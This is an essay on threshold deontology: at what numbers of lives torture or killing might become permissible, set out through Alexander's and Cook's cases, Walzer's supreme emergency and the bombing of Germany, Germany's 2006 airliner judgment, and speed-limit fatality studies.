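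- An additive threshold requires a surplus of 1,000 lives. The surplus is 1,500 − 2 = 1,498, so the torture is permissible.
- A multiplicative threshold requires 1,000 lives saved for each person tortured. Here the figure is 1,500 ÷ 2 = 750, so the torture is wrong.

The fixed threshold is the least plausible of these. If it takes 1,000 lives to justify any wrong, you may not lie to the bomber's sister or twist her arm to save 900 people. Cook thinks most threshold deontologists, and most ordinary people, would therefore let the threshold depend on which constraint is broken. The additive and multiplicative rules allow this, because each kind of wrong can have its own number.

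The additive rule goes wrong when there are many victims. Torturing one person requires saving 1,001 people, but torturing a hundred requires saving only 1,100, so each extra victim requires saving just one more person. The verdict also depends on whether we judge decisions separately or together, and it is hard to see why that should matter so much. Suppose there are ten bombs, and for each one interrogators could save 500 people by torturing one person. If we judge each decision separately, every torture is wrong, because the surplus is only 499. If we judge them together, the ten tortures save 5,000 people, the surplus is 4,990, and all ten become permissible.

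The multiplicative rule avoids both problems, since the ratio is 500 to 1 whether we count one bomb or ten. But it has trouble with very large numbers, as Wonnell (2011) shows in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*. We might think that killing ten innocent people is justified only if it saves ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Suppose that an atomic bomb would kill 10 million innocent people and save the whole human race of 7 billion. The ratio is only 700 to 1, so the rule would forbid using the bomb, and everyone would die, including the 10 million. A ratio that falls as the numbers grow could avoid this, but then we would have to say how quickly it falls. Wonnell doubts that mathematical functions are the right way to think about the limits of constraints, because our moral judgements change abruptly and following a rule doesn't feel like working out a sum.

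Another question is which harms count toward the total. The philosopher Samantha Brennan suggested two limits, which Cook discusses. Each person who benefits must have at least a certain amount at stake, so that no number of minor headaches could help to justify a murder. And at least one of them must stand to lose as much as the victim would. Cook objects that the second condition makes a single person too important. It forbids cutting off one person's arm to save a million people's thumbs, but if one more person would lose an arm, all the thumbs can count. Brennan could reply that this person's loss is what makes the demand on the victim reasonable, but it still seems strange that a million thumbs could make no difference without it.

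### One life short of the threshold

All these rules need a constant, and Alexander's most basic objection is the familiar question of why it should be 1,000 lives and not 900. In his account of stringency, Moore explains what kind of fact would answer the question, but he doesn't provide the number.

Alexander also argues that thresholds would have absurd results even if we could locate them. Suppose that torturing an innocent person becomes permissible once it would save 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden 99 hostages beside a bomb, so the police may not torture the terrorist's innocent mother. A man in a wheelchair is far enough away to survive the blast, though he might be injured. The police trick him into moving closer. Because 100 people will now die if the bomb goes off, the police may now torture the mother. They do, the terrorist talks, and all 100 survive. The man may even be better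 off, since he has escaped the risk of injury.

Cook replies that the police may not lure the man into danger, because that would use him as a means to torturing someone else. Cook also compares each act with what would have happened without it. Without the luring, 99 people would have died and the man would probably have been hurt, so he doesn't count as a life saved by the luring. This seems right about the luring, but it leaves the torture permissible once the man is there, whether he was lured or took a wrong turn. The 99 hostages would then have good reason to hope that a stranger wanders into danger, because that would make it permissible to rescue them.

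In another of Alexander's cases, the terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb. The police begin to torture the terrorist's mother, and the terrorist reveals where one of the hostages is. Only 99 are now in danger, which is below the threshold, so it seems the police must stop. If they do, they have tortured someone to save one person, which the threshold was supposed to rule out, and the other 99 hostages have only counted toward the threshold without being saved.

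Cook answers that the police should carry on, because the torture as a whole is justified by the 100 lives it will save. If the terrorist stopped talking after revealing 50 locations, the torture would never have been permissible. This avoids the absurd result, but the police would have to know in advance how the interrogation will end. It also means that two police forces could face the same choice, each with an innocent woman in custody and 99 hostages still in danger, and only the force that had already been torturing its prisoner would be allowed to torture her. Cook can say that the past matters in morality, as it does when someone has made a promise, but it is harder to accept that having already hurt the woman gives the police permission to hurt her again.

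Alexander's last case involves 100 hostages and two innocent siblings of the terrorist. The police don't know whether torturing one sibling will be enough to save the hostages, so they torture both. By assumption, they may torture one person to save 100 people, but they may not torture two. Alexander asks whether they have violated the rights of both siblings or only one, and if only one, which. A defender of the threshold could say that they have wronged both, since neither torture was part of a plan the police were allowed to carry out. But then the police have wronged each sibling by doing something they would have been allowed to do to that sibling alone.

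These cases do most damage to a jump, because one person's arrival then turns a grave wrong into something close to a duty.

### Reasoning past the threshold

Suppose the bomb threatens 5,000 people, far more than the threshold. Torturing one relative would save 4,998 of them, and torturing a second would save the last two. On the usual definition, consequentialism simply takes over past the threshold, so you should torture the second relative too, even though it would ordinarily be wrong to torture one person to save two. Alexander and Moore's entry treats this as an unsolved problem and mentions the alternative of still giving extra weight to what the agent does.

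Moore's idea that the more stringent obligation prevails gives a better answer. The obligation not to torture the second relative is as stringent as before, and torturing them would now save only two lives, so the second torture is wrong. But we have to apply the test to each torture separately, because two tortures that together save 5,000 people would meet a ratio of 1,000 lives saved per person tortured, even if the second saved only two of them.

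This answer brings back the worry that a threshold deontologist is really a consequentialist who gives extra weight to her own acts. Someone who counts torturing a person herself as equivalent to 1,000 deaths can reach the same verdicts as a threshold deontologist. But most consequentialists think everybody should aim at the same best outcome. On the weighted view, you should let other people torture 500 innocent victims rather than torture one yourself to prevent it, even though 500 tortures are worse than one. Consequentialists usually find this feature of deontology irrational, so calling the weighted view consequentialist doesn't bring it much closer to theirs.

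Alexander objects that people aren't resources for others below the threshold but suddenly become resources above it. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, replies that the constraint still applies above the threshold, even though you may act against it. Johnson compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. One gives a million dollars to a very efficient charity, and we would admire her for doing it with pride and without hesitation. The other kills an innocent bystander to reach a bomb detonator that someone has placed inside the bystander's body. We would be disturbed if he felt the same way. Johnson thinks he should feel "tragic-remorse", a kind of remorse suited to an act that was right but compromised somebody's dignity.

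Most people would agree that decent people should feel terrible about killing, and a consequentialist can agree too, since people who don't are dangerous. Whether the constraint against killing still applies depends less on these feelings than on what it still requires, such as compensating the victim's family or refusing to kill a second person to save two more.

### Moore and Waldron

Moore debated thresholds with the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron at Albright College in Pennsylvania in April 2021. The event's page, *Threshold Deontology*, lists Moore's 1989 article and 2018 chapter, and Waldron's essays "What Are Moral Absolutes Like?" (2012) and "Reflections on 'Supreme Emergency'" (2020).

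Waldron has long defended an absolute ban on torture. Writing in 2005 about American government lawyers who had tried to narrow the ban, Waldron objected to the bomb example because it relies on the assumptions that officials won't lie about what is at stake, that permission to torture won't spread to less urgent cases, and that no corps of professional torturers will form and look for work. Waldron also argued that the legal ban represents a wider principle that law should not rule by brutality, so an exception would weaken other protections too.

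Moore can accept much of this, since he has said that real interrogators will almost never reach the threshold. Wonnell makes a similar point against thresholds in general, arguing that they are open to political abuse because officials have so much freedom to decide which acts a constraint covers and when it can be overridden. But these arguments are about what the law should permit and what officials should believe about their own situation. They don't show that it would be wrong to torture one person if a million really would die otherwise.

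Alexander and Moore's entry describes several ways an absolutist might avoid the problem that case raises. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that such situations are beyond morality and that in them we just act. Others hold that the torturer acts wrongly but deserves praise. Alexander and Moore reply that a morality that condemned the act but praised the person would be oddly incoherent and would give the interrogator no guidance. The remaining option is to say that a million people should die, which many people find harder to believe than that the threshold has no exact location.

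### Using people's judgements to find the number

Cook thinks common moral judgement can locate thresholds. Cook replaces the single cut-off with a range. In Ellis's hostage series, murdering one person might be wrong if it saves fewer than 50, optional if it saves between 50 and 100, and required if it saves more. The range begins where people, on average, become unsure what to do, and ends where they become sure again. To find these two points for each constraint, researchers would ask people about a variety of imaginary cases and average their considered judgements.

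Cook had no such survey, but philosophers and psychologists have since run experiments that come close to one, which Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues describe in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*. In one experiment, participants read about Harry, who can save some people from a terrorist attack, but only with a plan that kills bystanders. In the story, all the deaths and rescues were certain. Each participant read one version and rated how confident they were about whether Harry should go ahead, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should).

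| Killed | Saved | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100 | Most were confident that Harry should not do it |
| 1 | 2 | About evenly split |
| 1 | 100 | Most were confident that Harry should do it |

An absolutist would refuse all three plans, and a consequentialist who counts deaths would accept all three. Since the average moved from one side of the scale to the other, the researchers conclude that people may reason as threshold deontologists do. They also rule out a consequentialist who merely thinks killings are worse than other deaths, because the people Harry saves would otherwise be killed too. The experiment doesn't rule out someone who gives extra weight to the killings Harry himself commits.

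Harry saves one more person than he kills in both of the first two versions, but people were much more willing to have him kill in the version where he kills one to save two. In a second study, the average answers were nearly identical for killing one to save two, killing 10 to save 20, and killing 100 to save 200. People seem to use something like a multiplicative threshold. Nelkin and colleagues think this may be rational, since killing 100 to save 200 looks equivalent to a series of 100 trades of one for two. The same consideration counted against the additive rule in the case of the ten bombs.

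Real bomb cases involve uncertainty, which the experiments also tested. People gave nearly the same ratings to a plan that would certainly kill one person to save five and a plan with a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 to save five. They were less tolerant of uncertain rescues. They generally favoured killing four people to save five for certain, but opposed killing four for a 1 per cent chance of saving 500, though the expected number saved is also five. Torture might well fail to reveal where a bomb is. If it takes 1,000 lives to justify torturing one person and the torture has a 5 per cent chance of working, 20,000 people must be in danger for the expected number saved to reach 1,000, and the threshold is higher still if the participants are right about uncertain rescues.

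People also cared where on the scale a risk ended up. They thought Harry should raise four bystanders' risk of death from 0 to 25 per cent to save two people, but not from 75 to 100 per cent, although each increase adds one expected death. They showed no significant preference between raising the risk from 0 to 95 per cent and raising it from 95 to 100 per cent, although the first adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second adds 0.2. Nelkin and colleagues say that no existing deontological theory explains this.

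The results are a problem for Cook, who insists that a view counts as deontological only if its thresholds are high, and gives 50 to 1 as an example of a high enough ratio. If the threshold is the point where people are most divided, it lies at about two lives saved for one taken, which is lower than the ratios Cook thinks would already make the view a mixture of deontology and consequentialism. The answer also depends on how researchers describe the case. People are more willing to act when a story is concrete, with a missile heading for a house, than when it is abstract. This may explain the apparent inconsistency between one study, where people favoured killing four to save five, and another, where they were split about killing one to save two.

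If each participant reads only one version, the average response also doesn't show any individual's threshold. Some participants may be absolutists and some consequentialists, with only the rest changing their minds as the numbers grow. And someone unsure whether constraints are absolute might become more confident that Harry should act as more lives are at stake, without believing in a threshold.

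### Whether agreement could supply a reason

Better surveys might remove some of these problems. But Alexander, whom Cook quotes, has said that even if almost everyone put the threshold at 56, that judgement would still need "some deeper explanation". Cook asks why. On Cook's view, morality consists of the intuitions behind our judgements, because they reflect what the group values. The judgement would then need no deeper explanation, and different cultures may have different thresholds, none closer to the truth than the others.

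This does turn agreement into a reason, but it has a serious drawback. If a community is content to torture one innocent person to save three, its threshold is three, and a member who thinks this monstrous is mistaken until enough other people change their minds. Cook rightly says that people can reconsider their judgements, but this doesn't answer Ellis's point that a whole group can be mistaken. Cook also leaves out the judgements of absolutists and committed consequentialists because they conflict with common sense, which makes agreement easier to reach by excluding people who disagree about whether there is a threshold.

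Agreement could also supply a reason for a particular threshold if people chose a rule before knowing how it would affect them. Wonnell considers whether constraints should yield when everyone would expect to benefit from suspending them. Suppose a lot will pick one of 101 strangers, whom interrogators could torture to save the other 100. Before the lot is drawn, each stranger has a 100 in 101 chance of dying if the interrogators refuse to torture, and a 1 in 101 chance of being tortured if they don't. Everyone therefore has reason to agree to the torture. But if being tortured is as bad as dying, the same reasoning holds when torturing one person would save only two. So this kind of agreement does give a reason for a threshold, but it puts the threshold where a consequentialist would.

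The strangers would want a higher threshold if they expected officials to make mistakes. If interrogators torture ten innocent people for every bomb they stop, the agreement is worth accepting only if a typical bomb would kill more than ten. If officials would also exaggerate the danger, it might not be worth accepting at any threshold. Wonnell worries that officials will override constraints on the grounds that people would have agreed to it beforehand, and suggests that the idea of inalienable rights is often a practical expression of that fear.

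## States that kill innocent people in an emergency: the bombing of German cities and Germany's airliner law

The proposed thresholds for torture are numbers of lives, and nobody has explained why they should be those numbers and not others. A state might try to do without a number. In an argument about the bombing of German cities, the American political philosopher Michael Walzer uses a kind of harm as the threshold instead. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to count lives at all when it ruled on a law for shooting down hijacked airliners.

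### Walzer's supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) argues that armies may not aim at civilians, because civilians have rights that a just cause doesn't cancel. He makes an exception for a "supreme emergency", a phrase Winston Churchill used early in the Second World War. The danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. A country about to lose a border province faces an imminent danger but not a horrifying one, so its army may not attack civilians to keep it. Even in a supreme emergency, leaders may attack civilians only if they have no other way to fight and win.

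Walzer's example is the British bombing campaign. In June 1940 British orders still forbade indiscriminate bombing and required crews to identify their targets. After the German raid on Coventry that November, crews were ordered to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 they had to aim at built-up areas rather than dockyards or aircraft factories. The orders changed partly because the bombers couldn't hit anything smaller. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the planes managed to attack their target, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it.

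Walzer writes that the campaign killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. He defends it only from the defeat of France in the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. In July 1942 Churchill observed that Germany's losses in Russia and the arrival of American men and munitions had opened other ways to win. Far more German civilians died in the raids after that summer than before it, including those killed at Dresden in 1945. Walzer puts the Dresden dead at about 100,000, several times what historians now estimate.

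Defenders of the later raids said the bombing would shorten the war and so save lives overall. Walzer thinks this would not justify the raids even if it were true. Using an invented figure, he says that killing 278,966 civilians to prevent a probably larger number of deaths would be a "fantastic, godlike, frightening, and horrendous act". He condemns the atomic bombing of Hiroshima for the same reason. In his view, saving more lives than you take is not enough, and he doesn't suggest that a large margin would change that.

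### Kinds of harm and their edges

If a rule let a state bomb civilians to save 100,000 lives, we could ask why saving 99,999 would not be enough. The extermination of a people is not open to this question in the same way, because it ends the people itself, which a smaller massacre would leave in existence. This gives us a reason for the verdict to change there, much as chemistry gives us a reason why water freezes at a particular temperature.

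But kinds of harm have unclear edges too. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, finds four descriptions of the threshold in Walzer's writings:

- a threat to morality itself
- an age of barbarism in which a conqueror exterminates or enslaves whole peoples
- the extermination or enslavement of a single people
- a threat to the "survival and freedom" of a political community

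These are very different. If the last one is enough, a state that merely faced losing its independence might be allowed to bomb its enemy's cities. The word "enslavement" is also unclear, since people have used it for ancient slavery, for what the Nazis planned in Eastern Europe, and for life there under Soviet domination.

Primoratz proposes a narrower threshold, which he calls "moral disaster" and which covers only the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land. He leaves out enslavement because enslaved people can hope to be freed, whereas nobody can undo an extermination. But an expelled people can hope to return, and some peoples have kept their identity through generations of exile, so it isn't clear that expulsion is more final than enslavement.

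The definition of an emergency also depends on numbers. An enemy who means to kill every member of a people plainly meets it, and one who means to kill a few hundred plainly doesn't. But if the enemy means to kill a third, we have to decide whether that is enough, and if we set the minimum at a third, we can ask why it isn't a quarter.

### Why survival should count for more than lives

Walzer needs to explain why saving a political community permits something that saving the same number of lives would not. He rejects the answer that it is "only a matter of arithmetic", since a nation contains more people than the bombing would kill. On that view, a large nation would be allowed to do more than a small one. He says that we can live in a world where people sometimes murder individuals, but that a world in which whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable. A political community has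 a way of life that its ancestors developed and its members hope to pass on, and Walzer counts the survival and freedom of such communities among the highest values of international society.

Suppose an enemy is about to kill 100,000 people. Walzer's argument could permit bombing the enemy's cities if the victims make up an entire nation, but it seems not to if they are scattered across fifty countries. Each victim loses a life in either case, so only the destruction of the nation can explain the difference.

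Reiner (2015), in *'Supreme Emergencies', Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, defends Walzer by arguing that a community matters only because it matters to its members. It shapes who they are, so they have an interest of the highest order in belonging to one that governs itself. This argument works well for people who would survive a conquest and have to live without their community. It is weaker for extermination, which leaves no survivors to live with the loss, although people do want their communities to outlast them. In both cases, Reiner's argument shows that losing a community is a further serious harm. It is harder to show that preventing this harm permits killing people who did nothing to cause it, when preventing 100,000 separate murders would not.

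The philosopher C.A.J. Coady, whose criticisms Primoratz reports, asks why only states should get the exception. Walzer denies that an individual may kill an innocent bystander in self-defence, however desperate the situation. Coady thinks that if survival is so important, rebel movements, and perhaps even large corporations and individuals, should get the exception too, and it would no longer be rare. He concludes that nobody should have it. Primoratz agrees that the exception can't be reserved for states but would give it to peoples, with or without a state. Walzer later accepted that a stateless group might have a case if it faced genocide.

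The Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman objected that Walzer's supreme emergency exception applies regardless of how many people are killed and saved. Benbaji (2010) sets out the argument in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*. A powerful, aggressive state is about to exterminate a small, decent one, and threatens nobody else. The small state can save itself only with weapons of mass destruction, which would kill more innocent people than it has citizens to save. On the usual understanding of supreme emergency, it may use them. If it had 10,000 citizens and had to kill 300,000 enemy civilians, it would kill thirty innocent people for each one it saved. Threshold deontologists who write about torture usually require many lives to be saved for each victim. So Walzer's exception can't rest only on the number of deaths being high enough to override a constraint.

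Statman asked whether self-defence could explain the exception. You may kill ten people who are trying to murder you, so self-defence, like the exception, depends fairly little on numbers. Self-defence would also explain why the United States may not deflect an asteroid from New York to Libya, since the Libyans aren't attacking anyone. But the right to kill attackers depends on whether they are responsible for the threat, and a German child or street cleaner was not responsible for Hitler's war. Statman concluded that the exception has no moral basis.

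Benbaji tries to rescue it by arguing that some murders are worse than others because the killers believe their victims have no moral worth and think they are doing good by getting rid of them. If such "dehumanizing" killings are bad enough, preventing them could be worth a larger number of ordinary wrongful killings. He thinks the destruction of the small state might even be worse than killing two million innocent people on the other side.

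This turns the exception back into a weighing of harms, but nobody has said how many ordinary killings one dehumanizing killing is worth, or how we could find out. It also makes the exception depend on what the killers believe. An army that exterminated a people for their oil, without believing them worthless, might not meet Benbaji's conditions, though it would kill them and destroy their community all the same.

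### How close the danger has to be

The emergency that Walzer describes lasted two years, which is a long time for a danger to be imminent. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, points out that Walzer uses "imminent" in two senses. The danger must be present and real, and it must be so close that leaders have no alternative to attacking civilians.

Nazism was no less horrifying in 1943 than in 1941. On Walzer's account, the emergency ended because a German victory had become less likely and Britain had other ways to fight. Both are matters of degree. Walzer says that the bombing was more justifiable the more certain a German victory seemed without it, but he thinks it makes no sense to put numbers on the probabilities. So although the kind of harm is fixed, we still have to decide how likely it must be, and we can ask why a 30 per cent chance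 of a Nazi victory should be enough if a 20 per cent chance is not.

The end date could reasonably have been different too. The Soviet Union had been fighting Germany since June 1941 and the United States since December, so a critic could date the end of the emergency at least six months earlier than Walzer does. Most of the deaths came after either date, but the choice affects whether we think the British wronged the people they bombed in the spring of 1942.

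Leaders also have to judge whether killing civilians will work. Walzer says they can't be sure, and must "wager" a definite crime against an immeasurable evil after taking the best advice they can get. Primoratz objects that this gives too little weight to the people whose lives are wagered. He would require very strong reasons to believe that the attacks will succeed and that nothing else will.

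The bombing of Germany would probably not pass this test. Bellamy notes that German production more than tripled between February 1942 and July 1944. He also disputes that Britain had no alternative. Leaders of the Royal Air Force had favoured attacking cities since the First World War, but in the 1930s the officer John Slessor argued for using aircraft against an army's supply lines, communications and headquarters. If Slessor's view had prevailed, the government would have had more options in 1940.

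Walzer can reply that he only asked us to suppose Britain had no alternative, a supposition he calls a "fantasy". The history then counts against his example but not his principle. But Bellamy's point applies to other cases. An air force that spends twenty years preparing to bomb cities may have no other way to fight when the emergency comes, and it seems wrong for enemy civilians to lose their protection because of its earlier choices.

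Another problem is who decides that an emergency is supreme. Bellamy says that Serbian leaders in the 1990s could have claimed one in Bosnia and Kosovo, though he doesn't find the claim very plausible. Stephen Nathanson, another critic whom Primoratz discusses, thinks that many Americans would have described their situation this way after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the attackers' supporters would have said the same of theirs. Nathanson adds that Britain in 1940 was not itself facing extermination or enslavement, so on a strict reading even Walzer's main example fails. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends the doctrine as tightly limited. The limits are tight as written, but frightened governments would apply them, and the people they planned to bomb would have no say.

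### An act that is necessary and still wrong

Walzer thinks leaders incur guilt by killing civilians even in a supreme emergency. The civilians' rights are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden", and a leader who orders the bombing must accept the "burdens of criminality". According to Bellamy, Walzer therefore thinks British leaders were right not to honour Arthur Harris, who ran the bombing campaign. Harris is an awkward example because he took command in early 1942, so nearly all his raids came after the emergency had ended and were unjustified on Walzer's own view. Churchill, who had approved the policy when Walzer thinks it was necessary, kept his honours.

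According to Primoratz, the Canadian philosopher Brian Orend thinks that leaders in a supreme emergency act wrongly whatever they do, and that we may excuse their acts but not justify them, because they act out of terror, like a man who grabs a bystander to shield himself from a murderer. Primoratz answers that governments don't decide to bomb cities in that state. They discuss it in committees, with time to consider alternatives, and would send anyone who panicked out of the room.

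Statman considers the same response in *Moral Tragedies, Supreme Emergencies and National Defence* (2006). He finds it attractive to treat the situation as a tragic dilemma, in which every choice is wrong, but argues that this approach fails. It also doesn't help with the threshold. If only bombing is wrong in an ordinary war, but refusing to bomb is also wrong in an emergency, a threshold is still needed to determine when refusing becomes wrong. Walzer's view that the leader who orders the bombing is guilty has the same problem, because it doesn't specify when he should incur that guilt.

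### Germany's airliner law

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany faced a similar threat in January 2003, when an armed man circled over Frankfurt in a small aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. An act of January 2005 gave the armed forces power to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to avert the danger. The order had to come from the defence minister or a deputy. Six people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which struck the power down in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*.

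One ground was technical. The power was based on disaster relief, for which the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons, so the whole provision was void. The other ground concerned the passengers and crew.

The German constitution lets parliament limit the right to life by statute, so if life were the only right involved, the Court could have weighed the passengers' lives against others. But the constitution also makes human dignity inviolable, and the Court held that this bars the state from treating a person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked plane are helpless, and the hijackers are already treating them as objects. The Court reasoned that the state would do the same by shooting the plane down, because it would kill them as a means of saving others and decide on its own whether they live.

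That is why the number of people on the ground made no difference. The act set no minimum, and the Court didn't suggest that a higher number could have made it constitutional, so the verdict would be the same whether the plane were heading for an office with ten people in it or a stadium with 70,000. The Court did weigh lives when it considered planes carrying only attackers. It asked whether shooting them down would work, whether anything milder would do, and whether the gain was in proportion to the harm. It concluded that dignity was no obstacle, because the attackers had caused the danger and could end it by giving up. So a person's responsibility for the threat determines whether the state may weigh that person's life against others at all.

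Some people argued that the passengers would die anyway. Suppose there are 150 of them and the plane would kill 5,000 people in a city. If the air force does nothing, 5,150 people die. If it shoots the plane down over empty fields, only the 150 passengers die, all of whom would have died anyway. This case is harder for a defender of constraints than Ellis's hostage series, where the person you murder would otherwise have lived.

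The Court answered that dignity doesn't depend on how long a person has left to live, and that officials would rarely know the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told the judges that interceptors can see little of what is happening on board, and that the hijackers' intentions would generally remain guesswork until the end. Passengers might also intervene, as they may have done on the fourth plane on 11 September. This uncertainty is a strong reason not to give ministers the power, but it would no longer apply if they could be certain the passengers were doomed. The case against shooting down the plane would then rest on dignity alone, when doing so would take a few minutes of life from the passengers and save 5,000 people.

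It is also doubtful that the state would be using the passengers. An interrogator who tortures the bomber's relative needs the relative's suffering to get the information. The air force doesn't need the passengers and would be glad to find the plane empty. A better statement of the Court's worry may be that the state would decide that some innocent people should die so that others could live.

### The people on the ground

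Critics reply that the state owes protection to the people on the ground too, who are as innocent as the passengers and also have dignity. So a minister who lets the plane hit the stadium also seems to be deciding who lives.

The Court accepted that the state has a duty to protect people on the ground, and that in special cases there may be only one effective way to do so. But it held that the state may use only means that the constitution allows, and that the passengers are also entitled to protection. Shooting the plane down would both deny them that protection and attack them directly. In effect, the Court put the duty not to kill before the duty to prevent killings by others, which is a constraint in the ordinary sense.

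This settles the conflict by ranking the duties, and the people on the ground could fairly ask for a better reason. The Court noted that they usually can't get out of the way, and counted this in favour of shooting down a plane with only attackers on board. They are just as helpless when the plane also carries passengers, but in that case the Court gave their helplessness no weight.

### Refusing to count

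The Court recognised no threshold, so it didn't have to say where one lies. But this absolutism also means that no number of deaths could have changed its verdict. If saving 70,000 people in a stadium can't justify shooting down the plane, then neither can saving a million people living near a nuclear power station. The Court's position may be easier to accept because a hijacked plane can usually kill only a limited number of people.

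Bellamy, an absolutist, would forbid attacks aimed at civilians even in a supreme emergency, but he argues that the ban never really leads to catastrophe because there are always better alternatives. He also thinks that in an emergency leaders may take greater risks with enemy civilians' lives, provided they aim at military targets and the deaths are only foreseen. Leaders would still have to decide how many foreseen deaths are too many. A rule against only intended killing might also permit shooting down the airliner, since the fighter pilot is aiming at a weapon and doesn't need anyone on board to die. Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, criticizes Walzer for a similar distinction. On Neu's view, leaders who have reason to do something that they know will kill innocent people are already in a supreme emergency, whether or not they intend the deaths.

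The Court may not be completely absolutist either. The German legal scholar Lepsius summed up its answer to whether security may override individual lives as "definitely not", but the judgment covers only the use of the armed forces outside a state of war. The judges left open whether, and in what circumstances, the constitution requires people to sacrifice their lives if necessary to protect the community from attacks aimed at destroying it and its legal order. They did not decide this because the airliner law dealt with grave accidents and crimes, not attempts to abolish the state.

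If a later court recognised that duty, Germany would have a threshold based on the kind of threat, much like Walzer's and with the same unclear edges. Terrorists who fly a plane at a full parliament might want to destroy the state or only to kill parliament's most famous members, and the minister would have minutes to decide which. It would also be hard to explain why passengers who may not be killed to save 70,000 people in a stadium may be killed to save a form of government. Even if citizens owe their state a sacrifice that they don't owe strangers, many of the passengers might be foreigners.

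On Walzer's view, a leader who bombs civilians in an emergency still breaks the rules of war. The Court held that no statute may authorise shooting down innocent passengers, but it declined to say how criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order anyway. A German minister could therefore, like Walzer's leader, break the law to save the people in the stadium. The courts would have to decide whether to punish the minister, and it is hard to believe that they would ignore how many people had been in the stadium.

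## Speed limits: deaths accepted for the sake of convenience

Hijacked airliners are rare, so a court can forbid shooting them down without having to accept many deaths. Governments can't treat roads this way, because traffic kills people every year and slower traffic would kill fewer. *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (TRIP, 2026) puts road deaths in the United States in 2025 at 36,640. Yet states are still raising speed limits. A Missouri law that took effect in August 2026 allows 75 miles per hour instead of 70 on some rural highways (Andre, *MoDOT evaluating rural highways for potential 75 mph speed limits*, 2026). In December, an Arizona lawmaker proposed a two-year trial with no posted limit on part of Interstate 8 (Fischer, *Bill would remove speed limits on stretch of Arizona highway*, 2026).

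Higher speed limits mostly save drivers a few minutes per trip, whereas in the hostage, torture and bombing cases, people die so that others can live or keep their country. Legislators who vote for higher limits rarely say how many extra deaths would be too many.

### How many deaths a higher limit causes

In 1974 Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 on rural interstate highways, and 40 states did so. *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) calculates how much travel time those states gained for each extra death.

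We can't measure how speed affects deaths just by comparing fast roads with slow ones, because drivers slow down when a road is dangerous, for example in bad weather. When Ashenfelter and Greenstone made that comparison in a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), they found almost no connection between speed and deaths. The 1987 law gave them a change in speed unrelated to the weather. They studied 21 states that raised the limit and had usable data, comparing their rural interstates with those in seven states that kept the limit at 55, and with other main roads, where the law didn't allow an increase.

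The higher limit raised speeds by only about 2.5 miles per hour, or 4 per cent, but it raised fatality rates by about 35 per cent. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each extra death. Ashenfelter and Greenstone valued an hour at the average wage in those states, $12.33 in 1997 prices:

125,000 × $12.33 ≈ $1.54 million per death.

In the 2002 version of their study, Ashenfelter and Greenstone put the sampling error at about a third of this figure. Other researchers found smaller rises in deaths on the same kind of road, between 15 and 22 per cent. If the true rise was about half of what Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimated, drivers saved about 250,000 hours per death.

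Congress abolished the national speed limit in December 1995. The most recent estimate of the deaths that followed comes from *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (2019) by Farmer, who worked for a safety institute funded by insurers. Farmer compared death rates across states and years, allowing for unemployment, seat belt use, the share of young drivers and the general decline in deaths. Each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit was associated with 8.5 per cent more deaths per mile travelled on interstates and freeways, and 2.8 per cent more on other roads. Farmer concluded that higher limits had caused 36,760 extra deaths between 1993 and 2017, including 1,934 in 2017, about one in twenty road deaths that year. The institute was still citing this estimate in late 2026, in Avelar's *Speed*.

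The total is uncertain, partly because nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths are on the other roads, where the highest limit in the state often doesn't apply. The statistical range for the effect there is 0.9 to 4.7 per cent, so the number of extra deaths on those roads could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to two-thirds above it. Some researchers have denied that limits matter much. Vox described a 1999 Cato Institute study which concluded that the 1974 law had saved no lives, but pointed out that the study's method couldn't separate the effect of the law from that of seat belts, airbags and less drunk driving.

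### What the states were willing to pay

Economists describe this kind of trade using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, not on what they would accept to be killed. If 100,000 people would each pay $15 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $1.5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $1.5 million.

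Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat their figure as an upper limit, because a state that accepted an extra death in return for time worth $1.54 million must have valued preventing that death at less, or it would have kept the old limit. This assumes that legislators knew about the deaths and that their votes reflected what drivers wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone think legislators knew, since a widely distributed report had set out the evidence in 1984, and none of the states went back to 55. But legislators may have voted for a popular change without thinking about the deaths, in which case the figure would not show what they thought a life was worth.

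The US Department of Transportation uses a much higher value. In 2023 it valued a statistical life at about $13.2 million, whereas $1.54 million in 1997 prices is about $2.9 million in 2023 prices. At 125,000 hours saved per death, an official using the department's value would approve the higher limit only if an hour of travel time was worth more than about $105. At 250,000 hours, the threshold would be about $53, still well above the average wage.

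Ashenfelter and Greenstone suspect that published values are too high, because journals prefer statistically significant results. To show how this could happen, they treated each of their 21 states as a separate study. The average was $1.14 million across all the states, but $2.31 million across the three with significant results. This might justify halving the department's value, but half of $13.2 million is still more than twice what the states seem to have been willing to pay.

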